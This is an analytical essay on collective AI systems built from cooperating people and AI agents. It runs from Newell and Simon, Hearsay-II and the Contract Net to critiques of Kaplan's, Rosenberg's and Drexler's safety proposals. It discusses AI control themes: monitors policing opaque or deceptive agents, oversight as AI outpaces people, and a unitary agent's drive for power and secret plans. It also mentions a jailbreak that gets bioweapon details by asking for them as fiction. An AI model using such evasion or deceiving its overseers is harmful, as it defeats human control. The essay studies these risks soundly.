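# The Safety of AI Systems Built from Cooperating People and AI Agents

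## Where the idea of problem solving by many agents comes from

Developers can try to reach very capable AI by training one dominant model that holds a goal, makes a plan and carries it out. They can also combine many agents, including people, into one system whose abilities come from their joint work. Some researchers argue that the combined system is safer. Critics answer that a group of agents can be as dangerous as a single one. The two sides disagree about whether hard problems can be divided into smaller ones, whether agents catch each other's errors, whether people inside the system make it safer and bring human values into it, and whether those people will still have real work to do as AI improves.

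Suppose three AI systems and a human analyst prepare a company's annual financial report. One AI system collects the figures from the ledgers, a second drafts the text, and a third compares the draft with the figures. The analyst decides how to treat a disputed lease, sends the draft back twice and approves the final version. Each of the four is an *agent*, meaning a person or AI system that takes in information, chooses and acts within a larger system. A *model* is one trained AI network, and the three AI agents may well run on copies of the same model with different instructions. The four form a *collective system*, one whose abilities come from many agents working together. It would still be a collective system without the analyst. She is a *human participant* because she does part of the system's work, whereas the finance director who ordered the report is only its user. If the company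 instead gave the whole job to a single AI that held the goal, made the plan and carried it out, that AI would be a *unitary agent*.

Splitting the job into collecting, drafting and checking is a *decomposition*, meaning that someone can combine the answers to the smaller tasks into an answer to the whole. The precise explanation of why decomposition should help comes from the psychology of the 1950s.

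### Problem spaces and means-ends analysis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote computer programs to explain how people solve problems. Simon had first studied how organisations make decisions, and *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) traces much of his later thought to that subject.

In Newell and Simon's account, a solver works in a *problem space*, which consists of the states a problem can be in and the operators, or moves, that lead from one state to another. In a logic problem, the states are the expressions proved so far and the operators are the rules of inference. The solver starts in one state and looks for a sequence of operators that leads to a state satisfying its goal. Simon and Newell's article *Human Problem Solving*, based on the last chapter of their 1972 book of the same name, distinguishes the problem space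 from the *task environment*, which is the task as an experimenter would describe it. The task environment limits the possible problem spaces, and the problem space in turn limits the possible methods of solution.

Most problem spaces are far too large to search completely. The Logic Theorist, a program that Newell and Simon wrote with J. C. Shaw, found proofs in symbolic logic. Simon and Newell wrote that finding the same proofs by brute force would have meant examining a number of possibilities equal to 10 raised to a power in the hundreds or thousands. For its harder proofs, the program typically searched a tree of about fifty branches, using heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide which paths to try first and which to drop.

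*Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes its successor, the General Problem Solver. The program's main heuristic was *means-ends analysis*, which uses three kinds of goal: transform one object into another, reduce a difference between two objects, and apply an operator to an object. The program worked on logic and puzzles, but the financial report can illustrate how pursuing one kind of goal creates subgoals of the other kinds.

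1. The start is two sets of accounts, one in dollars and one in euros, and the goal is a single set in dollars. The solver compares the two states and finds a difference: there are two sets where there should be one.
2. It sets itself the goal of reducing that difference and looks for an operator that bears on it. Adding the accounts together would do.
3. It tries to apply the operator and fails, because nobody can add euros to dollars. The obstacle is a new difference, and removing it becomes a *subgoal*.
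4. Conversion at the official rate removes the obstacle. The solver then returns to the addition that it had put aside.

The solver uses each difference to pick out a few relevant operators, so it never lists every possible sequence of bookkeeping operations. When an operator does not yet fit, the solver applies the same procedure to the smaller problem that results.

### What a subgoal saves, and when

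Suppose a solution takes ten steps, with five choices at each. There are then 5^10 = 9,765,625 possible paths. Now suppose the problem has two independent halves of five steps each, and the solver can tell when it has finished either half correctly. Each half has 5^5 = 3,125 paths, so the solver has at most 6,250 paths to search, fewer than before by a factor of more than 1,500.

This reduction does not require a second agent. One solver who does the two halves in turn searches at most 6,250 paths. Two agents who take one half each search at most 3,125 apiece and finish in half the time. Splitting the problem therefore reduces the search by a factor of about 1,560, while adding the second agent only halves the time. Newell and Simon had a single solver in mind. They describe the human mind as performing one process at a time and holding only a few symbols in short-term memory, about seven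 by the usual estimate. Subgoals matter to such a mind because it cannot search widely.

The search shrinks only if both suppositions in the example hold. If the halves are not independent, so that each of the 3,125 ways of doing the first half needs its own search of the second, the solver faces 3,125 × 3,125 paths, which is the original 9,765,625. The solver must also be able to recognise a correct half. Simon (1962) illustrates this in *The Architecture of Complexity* with a safe whose lock has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly must expect to test half of the 100^10 settings, or fifty billion billion. If the lock is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one by one and needs about 500 trials. The dials are independent in both cases, so the search is shorter only because the burglar can tell when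 each dial is correct.

Simon's other parable concerns two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts. Tempus builds each watch in one run, and it falls to pieces whenever the telephone interrupts him. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so he loses only a few minutes' work when he is interrupted. If the chance of interruption is one per cent each time a part is added, Simon estimates that Tempus needs about four thousand times as long as Hora to finish a watch. The exact expected values give a ratio nearer two thousand, but the lesson is the same. In problem solving, a partial result that the solver can recognise as progress plays the role of the stable subassembly.

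Real problems seldom have wholly independent parts. Simon described a weaker condition, *near-decomposability*, in which the interactions among subsystems are weak but not negligible compared with the interactions inside each one. In the short run, each subsystem of such a system behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each depends only on the aggregate behaviour of the others, so a summary of that behaviour is enough.

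Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours it is nearly equal within each room but still differs between rooms. From then on, one temperature per room is enough to describe the slow exchange of heat between rooms. After several days the whole building is at one temperature. Simon represents the building as a matrix whose entry for cubicles *i* and *j* is the rate at which heat flows between them per degree of temperature difference. When he groups the cubicles by room, all the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than a small number ε.

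Departments in an organisation are like the rooms, because most people deal mainly with colleagues in their own department. In the financial report, the agent that totals the sales can work for days without the agent that totals the costs, and each needs only one figure from the other. The tax charge is harder to separate, because it depends on almost every other entry. Simon found the same difficulty in economics. Most industries trade heavily with only a few others, but consumption is strongly linked to nearly all of them, so he had to treat it as a special case.

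Simon calls the property a strong one that "vanishingly few" of all thinkable systems would have, yet he finds it nearly everywhere in nature. He argues that complex things form much faster when they grow out of stable parts, so those are the ones that have had time to appear. This is a good argument about organisms and empires, but it does not apply to a problem that someone has just posed, which never had to evolve and may not divide cleanly into parts. Whether the hard problems that people want AI to solve can be divided this way is an empirical question, which later experiments have examined.

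### A shared blackboard

By the 1970s researchers were building systems in which separate programs handled separate parts of a problem. Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system from Carnegie Mellon University, answered spoken questions about a collection of abstracts on artificial intelligence. Speech is hard to divide into independent pieces because uncertainty at one level of analysis carries over to the next. A listener who cannot distinguish "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings" has four possible phrases, and may need the rest of the sentence to choose among them.

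*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes a system in which thirteen programs, called knowledge sources, share one database, called the *blackboard*. Each knowledge source has a condition, which specifies when it can contribute, and an action, which adds a hypothesis to the blackboard or changes an existing one. The blackboard has levels for segments of sound, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases. One knowledge source activates another by making a change on the blackboard that satisfies the other's condition, not by calling it directly.

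The authors follow the system through one question, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which took 2.25 seconds to say.

1. The first knowledge source cuts the signal into segments, such as silences and fricatives, and scores each segment against 98 phone-like labels.
2. The new segments trigger a second knowledge source, which proposes several competing classes of syllable for each position, typically three to eight.
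3. The new syllables trigger a third, which looks them up in a dictionary of 1,011 words and typically puts forward about fifty candidate words per position.
4. Other knowledge sources join words into sequences, test the sequences against a grammar, predict which words could come before or after a promising phrase, and compare those predictions with the segments.
5. A rating program scores every new or changed hypothesis as it appears. Another ends the work when a complete sentence has a high enough score, or when the system has used up its resources.

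At any moment, far more actions are possible than the computer can carry out. A *scheduler* therefore estimates how much each waiting action would help to recognise the whole utterance, runs the one with the highest priority, and then recalculates the priorities. Erman and colleagues call this opportunistic problem solving, because the system works wherever its evidence is currently best. It can work down from a goal to subgoals, as in means-ends analysis, or up from the sound, and can mix the two while recognising a single sentence.

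The finished Hearsay-II system correctly interpreted 90 per cent of its test sentences, in a narrow test whose grammar allowed an average of 17 words to follow any given word. Its components were all individually unreliable, so Erman and colleagues relied on mutual support, in which a hypothesis became more credible as it fitted with other hypotheses and with the acoustic data. This support was not fully independent, because syllables, words and predictions all depended on the same initial segmentation of the signal, and an error there could cause errors at every higher level.

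### Announce, bid and award

Hearsay-II kept its data in one place and its control in one scheduler. Reid Smith, a Canadian defence researcher, wanted a design that centralised neither. He worked in *distributed problem solving*, which *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) defines as cooperation among decentralised and loosely coupled problem solvers. Loosely coupled solvers spend most of their time computing and little of it communicating. No solver has enough information to solve the whole problem alone.

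In such a network, a computer with a task to hand out has to find a suitable computer that is free. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, borrows a procedure for this from business. The computer, or node, with the task is its *manager*, and the node that carries it out is the *contractor*. A node can be a manager for some tasks and a contractor for others at the same time. Smith's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic across a wide area, in which some nodes have sensors but little computing power and others have computing power but no sensors.

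1. *Announcement.* Node 25, which has no sensors, broadcasts a task: gather signals and extract their features. The message gives the type of task and the manager's position, the conditions for bidding (the bidder must have a sensor and lie in area A), the information a bid must contain, and a deadline.
2. *Bid.* Each sensor node ranks the announcements it has received by the distance to their managers. Shortly before the deadline it sends a bid to the nearest. Node 42 replies with its position and a list of its three sensors.
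3. *Award.* The manager compares the bids and picks a set of nodes that covers its area with a good variety of sensors. It awards node 42 a contract that names two of the three sensors.
4. *Report.* The contractor sends interim results or a final one. The manager can end the contract at any point.

A contractor may also divide its task and announce the pieces, becoming a manager itself, so a hierarchy forms without being planned in advance. The cycle lets managers and contractors choose each other by different criteria, with managers selecting sensors spread over their area and contractors selecting a nearby manager. Bids in the Contract Net describe abilities but include no price, unlike those in the computational markets of later researchers.

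Smith's reasons for distributing the work were speed, reliability, ease of extension and a natural fit with problems spread over space. He says the protocol works best on problems that break into "relatively independent subtasks" and need little global information. This is Simon's condition again, now applied to the problems the protocol is used for.

Smith uses "reliability" to mean that the network keeps working when a node breaks down. The manager detects that its contractor has failed and announces the task again. Smith includes no step for detecting a node that describes itself falsely or confidently reports a wrong result. He had little need for one in a simulation where every node ran software written for the same purpose. Such a step matters more when the agents are AI systems whose aims nobody has fully verified.

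### Societies of mind

In 1962, Newell described the problem solver as an explorer, "a single personality, wandering over a goal net" and carrying one context along. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) quotes the passage as the conventional view of its day, which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert turned against at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the late 1960s, they and their students built a robot with a camera and a mechanical hand that copied structures made of children's blocks. This took hundreds of small programs, with names like Move, See and Grasp, and no single method worked well alone. For instance, the robot could rarely make out a block's shape by vision without also using knowledge of which objects it was likely to see.

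Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986) came from this experience. Its *Prologue* proposes that a mind can consist of many small parts, "each mindless by itself", which yield intelligence when they join in the right ways. Minsky calls these parts agents. Each is simple enough to understand, on the scale of a subroutine, and much smaller than an analyst or a present-day AI system. He calls a group of agents that does something more complex an *agency*. Builder is an agency that contains Move, See and Grasp, but it can also be treated as a single agent if we consider only the towers it makes.

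An unpublished draft that Minsky and Papert had written by 1976 gives some agents the job of disciplining others, by warning them or censoring forbidden thoughts. The draft is a theory of how one mind holds together, not a plan for AI systems that supervise each other. Singh warns against comparing Minsky's societies too closely to human communities, because people are general-purpose agents and Minsky's agents are highly specialised. Singh also notes that few people had tried to build much of the theory. The theory is therefore weak evidence that a group of capable, general-purpose agents will work well together. Its lasting contribution is the idea that what looks from outside like one intelligence may be an organisation of many agents.

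### People as partners

People do none of the problem solving in these designs. In an older paper, *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), who later directed American government funding for computing research, proposed a partnership between a person and a computer so close that the pair would think as no human brain had ever thought.

Licklider had kept a record of his own working hours in 1957, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He searched for data, converted it into comparable form and plotted graphs, but once he had a graph he needed only seconds to see what it meant. He had also often chosen what to attempt by how much clerical work it involved. Licklider admitted that one man's record of himself is weak evidence, but it suggested a division of labour. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses,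 choose the criteria and judge the results. Computers would do the work that could be reduced to routine, such as calculating, plotting, simulating and retrieving. People would also handle very improbable events, which are so numerous that their combined probability is often too large to ignore.

Licklider distinguished this partnership from two similar arrangements. In one, the machine only extends the person, as a tool does. In the other, engineers tried to automate everything but fell short, and human operators do whatever was too hard to automate. He called the second kind of system semi-automatic rather than symbiotic, even though it includes people. By his standard, an analyst who approves whatever the software produces is more like one of those operators than a partner.

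Licklider also did not expect the partnership to last. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he argued only for a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main advances together. A study group for the US Air Force had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

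He wrote this without alarm, which reflects the purposes of this early work. Newell, Simon and Minsky wanted to understand minds, the builders of Hearsay-II wanted accurate speech recognition, and Smith wanted fast networks that survived breakdowns. Licklider gave people the goals and the judging because he thought they were better at those things, and he didn't suggest that a machine might need restraining. The claim that such a system would also be safer came decades later, when Craig Kaplan and others took up the problem space and the division of labour as a plan for building very capable AI.

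## A planned network of people and AI agents

Craig Kaplan worked with Herbert Simon as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s and has spent most of his career since on systems that pool the judgement of many people. He now wants to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI that outperforms people at any cognitive task, as a network in which people and AI agents solve problems together. In *Four Gifts from AI's Founders*, Kaplan (2025) finds a "hidden blueprint" for it in Minsky's society of mind and draws on Newell and Simon to explain how the agents could communicate. He presented the idea at the AGI-24 conference in Seattle. *AGI & SuperIntelligence Presentations*, a web page from iQ Company, the consulting firm he founded in 1993, says in its summary of the talk that such a network may be both the safest and the fastest path to superintelligence.

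### Three problems with one large model

*Safe and Profitable SuperIntelligence* (Kaplan, 2024) starts with three problems Kaplan sees in the usual approach, in which a company trains one very large model and then tries to make it behave well.

The *transparency problem* is that nobody can understand a large language model by reading its contents. In early rule-based AI programs, a person could look up the rule behind an answer. A language model stores its knowledge in billions or trillions of numbers, and its developers cannot find the numbers that hold a particular fact or predict exactly how the model will respond to a request.

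This leads to the *design problem*, which is that developers do not understand a language model well enough to design the faults out of it. Kaplan has written about software quality at IBM, where engineers learned that preventing a defect costs less than finding it by testing. Developers of language models cannot easily follow that rule, so they train the model first and then pay people to provoke bad answers and mark them. Kaplan compares this to Whack-a-Mole, since a model can give an unlimited number of bad answers. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to make a bioweapon may do so if the user asks for realistic details for a novel. Kaplan also objects to Constitutional AI, in which one model supervises another using a written set of principles, because it makes AI responsible for the safety of AI.

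The *alignment problem* is that even if developers made a system safe at first, its goals could move away from humanity's once it acted on its own and thought far better than people do. Kaplan says his design solves the transparency and design problems, but only that it "helps solve" the alignment problem.

### Opaque agents on a readable network

The AI agents in Kaplan's network, each customised by further training, can stay as opaque as today's language models, but they have to work together through a common symbolic structure that people can read and audit. He compares this to a society with laws. People can't see into their neighbours' brains, but they can see what their neighbours do, and the law deals with that conduct.

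The symbolic structure is essentially Newell and Simon's problem space, used as a record-keeping format. Kaplan applied for a patent on an early version in 2001, when he had only human solvers in mind. *Method and system for asynchronous online distributed problem solving* (Kaplan, 2006) describes a tree whose nodes are sub-problems and full or partial solutions to them, along with a table of rewards. Contributors can add sub-problems during the work, and the customer can steer the work by changing the tree or the rewards.

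*WorldThink White Paper* (Kaplan, 2018) turns the patent into a plan for a public network and adds a rule about what counts as a step. Each step must serve a named goal and take a named action that moves the problem from one state to the next. In the earlier accounting example, converting euros to dollars is the action and a single set of accounts is the goal. An agent may arrive at a step by any process but must enter it in this form. The network was to run on Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and Ethereum's logs would record the author and time of every step.

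In Kaplan's network, the client offers larger rewards for the sub-problems that matter most, and solvers choose to work on them without anyone assigning the tasks. Hearsay-II, by contrast, needed a scheduler to select which program should run next, and Smith's managers had to choose among bidders.

In the 2024 design, people solve problems alongside the AI agents, teach the agents their expertise and values, and vote on the ethics and behaviour of the whole system. Craig Kaplan predicts in *Safe and Responsible SuperIntelligence with Dr. Craig Kaplan*, an interview on the podcast *Conversations with Zena, my AI Colleague*, that each person will eventually have a personal agent that carries their knowledge and values into the network. Millions of such agents would then represent humanity more broadly than a few employees of an AI company could.

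### One problem from posting to payment

Kaplan's 2018 example is a patient with a serious respiratory illness that her local doctors cannot diagnose. Her case would go through the network roughly as follows.

1. *Posting.* The patient agrees to release her medical history and test results without her name. The client, perhaps her hospital, posts the problem and sets the reward, the time limit, the qualifications that solvers need and the criteria for a successful answer. People make all of these choices.
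2. *Splitting.* Lung specialists around the world suggest dozens of allergens that might be the cause, and ruling out each one becomes a sub-problem. In 2018 Kaplan left the splitting to people, because he thought that formulating an ill-defined problem was nearly impossible to automate. In a later patent application, as Coin Insider's *AGI Architecture Takes Human-Centred Approach for Collaborative Future* describes it, a language model splits the request and passes the pieces to people according to their skills.
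3. *Choosing work.* Solvers look over the tree and choose sub-problems by the size of the reward and the quality of the work so far. A solver who meets a question outside her field can post it as a new sub-problem and offer part of her own reward for the answer. The network can also screen solvers by their record on similar problems.
4. *Working.* Each step goes into the log. If another doctor has already published a way to rule out the same allergen, the solver can reuse it, and that doctor earns a royalty if the client accepts the final answer.
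5. *Voting.* When solvers propose competing answers or competing next steps, the community of solvers votes. Voters can stake tokens, the network's currency, on their choice. A proprietary formula combines the number of votes, the tokens staked and the voters' reputations. This is the first check on the content of the work.
6. *Assembling.* The system joins the partial answers into a complete one and checks it against the client's criteria.
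7. *Accepting.* The client makes the last check by accepting or rejecting the diagnosis. Acceptance releases the payments. Solvers who voted for a rejected answer lose their stakes, and those who backed the accepted one receive an extra share.

The vote, the automatic check and the client's decision all measure the answer against what the client asked for. Voters make money by predicting what the client will accept, which encourages accuracy as long as the client can recognise a right answer. But nobody earns anything by pointing out a harm the criteria omit, such as the strain forty tests would put on a weak patient. If the client's purpose is harmful, these checks make the network better at serving it. Only the vote on ethics could stop such a client, and Kaplan describes that as a vote on the system's overall behaviour, not on individual jobs.

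Kaplan also expected the log to grow into a large, well-structured collection of solved problems, which machine learning could use to automate solutions to the common ones. Solvers would have a reason to help because they would earn steady royalties from the automated solutions. The human participants would therefore be training the agents that take over part of their work.

### Four assumptions

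The case for the network's safety and power depends on four assumptions, and researchers could test each of them separately.

| Assumption | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| An auditable network makes up for opaque agents. | Researchers plant agents with hidden faults, and auditors who see only the recorded steps miss many of them. |
| The whole network is always more capable than any of its parts. | The strongest single agent matches or beats the network on the same problems. |
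| Participation aligns the system with human values at the start. | The system's decisions conflict with the considered judgement of people who took no part in it. |
| The system stays safe once people can no longer keep pace. | The network catches fewer planted violations as it speeds up beyond what people can follow. |

The comparison with a lawful society supports the assumption about auditing only if an agent's recorded steps include its harmful acts and an auditor can recognise them.

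Kaplan makes a very strong claim about capability. He writes that the collective system will "always remain more powerful and intelligent than any of its components", because it can take in each new and better model as a further component. This could be true, for example, when agents decide by simple voting and their errors are independent. If 101 such agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time.

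Now suppose there are only three agents, again with independent errors. One is right 95 per cent of the time and the other two 70 per cent. The majority will be right only 89 per cent of the time, because the two weaker agents sometimes outvote the strong one. Giving more weight to agents with better reputations would help, but the best possible weighting lets the strong agent decide every time, so the group only matches its best member. The network could still beat its best member on a problem that it can split among agents who know different things. Kaplan's "always" is too strong, because whether his claim holds depends on the problem and on how much the agents differ in ability.

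The assumption about values has a philosophical basis. According to the summary of Building Champions for Life's podcast episode *Craig Kaplan's Vision for Transparent, Safe Superintelligent Systems* (2026), reason alone cannot produce a morality, so machines must receive their values from people as those people design them. It is less clear how the values would get from a person into an agent. In the Conversations with Zena, my AI Colleague interview, Kaplan speculates that a company such as Meta could create a personal agent at the press of a button from the social media data it already holds. He also asks listeners to behave well online because AI learns from people's behaviour as a small child does. His advice implies that people do not always behave as they think they should, so an agent trained on someone's posts may pick up habits that the person regrets, along with the values that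 Kaplan wants it to have.

Kaplan's boldest assumption is that the design "remains safe even when humans can no longer keep pace". He suggests that when agents think thousands of times faster than people, some agents can watch the others. He criticises a similar arrangement in Constitutional AI, where one AI also polices another. In his version, however, the watchers would carry the values of many different people and leave a record that others can audit. These differences help only if the watchers notice what the other agents get wrong, which is doubtful if all of them run on copies of the same model.

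### What Kaplan concedes

In his 2024 white paper, Kaplan accepts that the system's initial values may change as the superintelligence develops, and he offers ways to update its alignment and police bad agents. In the podcast interview, he agrees that an intelligence far beyond our own would be "very difficult, if not impossible" to control, though people might still influence it through its design. He wants people to stay in the network for as long as possible, as role models for the agents, but he is confident that they can keep up only "for the next few years".

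These concessions are hard to reconcile with the promise of safety at any speed. Once people fall behind, the agents must do the policing, guided by values that may have changed. The design may still be safer than a single opaque model, since it would have more points at which something could go right. But Kaplan has argued for a good start and some means of correction, which is a weaker claim than lasting safety.

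He also acknowledges that nobody had tried some parts. In 2018 he described the theory of problem solving as well established but its implementation on Ethereum as "much less-tested".

### The evidence from PredictWallStreet

Kaplan's main evidence that many ordinary minds can beat experts comes from the stock market. In 2006 iQ Company set up PredictWallStreet, which asked ordinary investors how they expected share prices to move. By 2018 it had collected more than 85 million opinions from more than 3.5 million people. Proprietary algorithms turned these into trading signals, which the company sold to clients. According to Kaplan's WorldThink paper, a fund that traded on the signals returned 17.5 per cent after fees in 2017, while the benchmark for funds of its type returned 1.73 per cent. iQ Company says the platform powered more than $2 billion in trades and contributed to a top-10 hedge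 fund performance in 2018. The company sold the business in 2020.

This was a real test in one respect, because the fund traded real money against professional competitors. How well it did is harder to judge. Kaplan says the fund beat its benchmark tenfold, but the ratio is so large partly because the benchmark return was close to zero. The fund was also *market-neutral*, meaning it balanced bets on rising shares against bets on falling ones. Such a fund can roughly double its return by doubling its positions, which also doubles its potential losses, so its return is weak evidence of skill unless we know how much risk it took. One or two good years are also a short record for an investment fund.

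We also cannot tell how much of the result came from the crowd. Kaplan describes three separate problems behind the 2017 performance: gathering opinions, turning them into signals, and building a balanced portfolio from the signals. The millions of investors took part only in the first. An algorithm could even have made money by betting against investors who were reliably wrong. The combined system would still have forecast well, but its success would not have shown that ordinary people are collectively wise.

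The largest gap is between PredictWallStreet, which was a poll, and the network that Kaplan now proposes. Kaplan writes in the WorldThink paper that aggregating answers is "quite different" from coordinating many people to solve a complex problem, and he offers his protocol as a way to coordinate them. iQ Company's *Research* nevertheless presents the Wall Street work as having established the principles behind the new design. The trading record supports the idea that pooled opinions can contain useful information, but it is not evidence that a group can split a hard problem, log its reasoning and put the parts back together.

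A forecasting record has even less to do with safety. Market prices soon show whether a forecast was right, but harmful advice from an AI system may go unnoticed for years. The investors in the poll could only submit opinions. They could not act in the system's name, hide a plan or persuade the others to work against its owner. They also shared the goal of profit, so the system never had to settle a conflict of values. The 2024 white paper does not report a relevant test, which would give opaque agents real tasks and some opportunity to do harm, and then measure how often the record, the votes and the human participants prevented it.

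Kaplan cites his patents as a sign that the design is feasible, since an American examiner must judge an invention technically feasible before granting a patent. But the examiner works from the written application and does not build the system to test its safety.

### The commercial case

Kaplan has a direct financial interest in his proposal. iQ Company's *AI & AGI Patents Pending* lists ten patent applications. Besides safety and alignment, they cover online advertising for superintelligent systems, a method of giving such systems self-awareness and more autonomy, and a "planetary intelligence" made of many such networks. According to iQ Company's timeline, the firm has been looking for partners to build the system since 2024. According to its *Consulting*, the firm offers the basic designs for free and sells advice to selected organisations.

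Kaplan treats profit as part of his safety argument. He considers a pause in AI development unrealistic, because a company or country that stopped would fall behind its rivals, and he sees regulation as at most a "speed bump". Investors, he argues, will choose a safer design only if it also makes them more money. He thinks his design would do so because it combines existing models, so a developer would not have to spend billions of dollars and wait two to ten years for a more powerful one. He argues that a company or country that reached superintelligence this way, two to three years earlier than current projections, would gain a very large advantage from being first.

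Developers plausibly respond to savings, but these come from combining existing models, while the safety comes from the audits, votes and human participants, which all take time and money. A competitor could combine the models and leave out these safeguards. Kaplan also expects that the first such system may keep improving until it dominates its rivals and the market. If that happened, the agents inside the network would still check each other, but there would be no comparable outside system to check the network.

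### Rosenberg's networks of human groups

Louis Rosenberg, who founded the company Unanimous AI in 2014, wants to reach superintelligence by connecting people to one another. In his *Collective Superintelligence*, people do the reasoning and AI carries ideas between them, whereas AI agents do much of the problem solving in Kaplan's network. Rosenberg argues that his design would include human values at every level of the system.

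Rosenberg, writing in VentureBeat, takes the idea from schools of fish. Each fish reacts only to its neighbours, but the groups of neighbours overlap, so information travels through the whole school. Human conversation has a similar limit, since it works best among four to seven people. In larger groups, each person gets less time to speak and the discussion breaks up into monologues. Rosenberg therefore divides a large group into many small ones, for example 1,000 people into 200 groups of five, and gives them all the same question at the same time. An AI agent in each small group follows the conversation, picks out its main points and presents them to a neighbouring group as if it were a member. A good argument can then spread to everyone, although nobody talks to more than a handful of people.

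The main experiment he reports used a photograph of a jar containing 659 gumballs. In an online survey, 240 people each estimated the number. The same people also discussed the question by text chat for four minutes and converged on one answer. They were split into 47 groups of five or six, each with an AI agent. The researchers also asked ChatGPT, using GPT-4, to estimate the number from the photograph.

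| Method | Error in gumballs | Error as a share of 659 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average individual in the survey | 361 | 55% |
| ChatGPT | 279 | 42% |
| Mean of the 240 survey answers | 163 | 25% |
| Linked groups in conversation | 82 | 12% |

The discussion produced an estimate with half the error of the survey mean. Rosenberg reports that the result was statistically significant (p < 0.001). However, everyone looked at the same jar, so the result doesn't show how well the method works on other questions, no matter how many people took part. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the AI agents from the effect of talking, which would have required small groups that discussed the jar without agents connecting them. The result for ChatGPT doesn't show how current models would perform.

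Rosenberg also recalls a public forecast from 2016, made with an earlier method in which people together steered a marker on a screen without speaking. A reporter challenged the company to name the first four horses in the Kentucky Derby in order, bet $20 on the group's answer and won about $11,000. Rosenberg admits that luck played some part. A single success at odds of 540 to 1 is striking, but we can't conclude much from it without knowing how the method did across all its public forecasts.

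Like Kaplan's trading results, these are tests of accuracy. Estimating the number of gumballs in a jar involves no conflict of values, so the experiment cannot support Rosenberg's claim that such a system would be "inherently aligned" with human morals. Language models also carry every message from one group to another. If they all leave out the same kind of argument, the groups may agree on something they would have rejected if they had heard that argument. Researchers could check for this by comparing what each group said with what its agent passed on. Rosenberg has an interest in favourable results, since his company has developed this technology for a decade.

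His design does avoid Kaplan's hardest assumption. Because people do all the reasoning, the system cannot outpace them and never has to stay safe without them. But it is slower and may be less capable. The groups needed four minutes to agree on a single number, and a competitor using only AI agents would not have to wait for people.

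## Specialised AI services with people choosing the plan

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, gives people a narrower role than Kaplan and Rosenberg do. In his design, AI systems may do nearly all of the work, including the planning, while people set the goal and choose among the plans. Drexler, who had written about computational markets in the 1980s, argued in 2019 at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that AI could become superintelligent without being a unitary agent. In 2023 he added a description of how to divide a large task so that no single system holds the goal, the plan and the means of carrying it out.

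### General ability as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) defines a *service* as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. One of his main examples is translation, where the system receives a text, returns a text and stops. Translating may require extensive knowledge of history or chemistry, but the system uses that knowledge only to translate. In a book review on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagines a superintelligent Google Translate that handles puns across hundreds of languages but is still just a translation app.

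General intelligence includes the ability to take on a task that nobody prepared for. Drexler argues that a collection of such services can have this ability, because developing a new service can itself be a service. Suppose a hospital needs software to read a new type of scan. One service discusses the doctors' needs with them. Others propose a design, train the software, try to make it fail and monitor it in use. The hospital receives a fixed program that reads scans and cannot redesign itself. The development services then pool the hospital's experience with that of other hospitals and build the next version. Drexler calls the full range of such services *Comprehensive AI Services*, or CAIS.

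Drexler extends this to AI research. If AI can automate any human task, it can automate the tasks of AI researchers, and will then speed up its own improvement. In his account, some tools build better tools and none has to modify itself, whereas earlier writers had pictured a single agent that rewrites itself.

This depends on separating learning from competence, which we tend to think of together because people get better at their work by doing it. Drexler points out that an expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve hard problems. Developers can likewise train an AI system, stop its learning and test the exact version they release.

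Drexler argues that all these services together need not amount to one agent with a goal of its own. Many writers on AI safety had assumed that they would, often relying on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Under this theorem, an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a number. Drexler replies that these conditions are easy to meet. A system that acts only once cannot be inconsistent, so it meets them whether or not it has plans for the world.

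A group of consistent agents also need not behave like a single consistent agent. Suppose three services rank three factory sites. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. However, a developer could still connect services so that they all pursue one goal, and Drexler accepts that agent-like behaviour could also emerge by accident.

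He expected selection for efficiency to discourage hidden ambitions. If developers select a system for quality and low cost on a bounded task, any computation it uses for something else counts against it. The argument fails for open-ended objectives. A system rewarded for a company's profits may well do better by acquiring more money and influence.

Drexler concluded that agents with general, self-directed abilities would offer "no compelling value", because services could do everything useful that such agents could. He still saw risks, since services could help malicious people, produce addictive applications, or build the dangerous agents he considered unnecessary. Because so many people wanted to build such agents, he thought somebody probably would unless others prevented it.

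### A factory built by an open agency

By 2023, large language models could write many different plans in response to one request, and users discarded most of their outputs. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* builds on this practice. It describes an *open agency*, in which some models propose plans, others criticise them, and a third group of agents carries out the chosen plan. Drexler contrasts this with a unitary agent on four points.

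| | Unitary agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Inside the agent, by default including a drive for power | Supplied as prompts to several models |
| Plans | Inside the agent, possibly unreadable and in effect secret | Proposed by several models and selected with the help of independent critics |
| Actions | Taken by the agent, possibly against opposition | Taken in small steps by various task agents |
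| Control | People confront one powerful, possibly deceptive agent | Independent monitors guide revisions of the plan |

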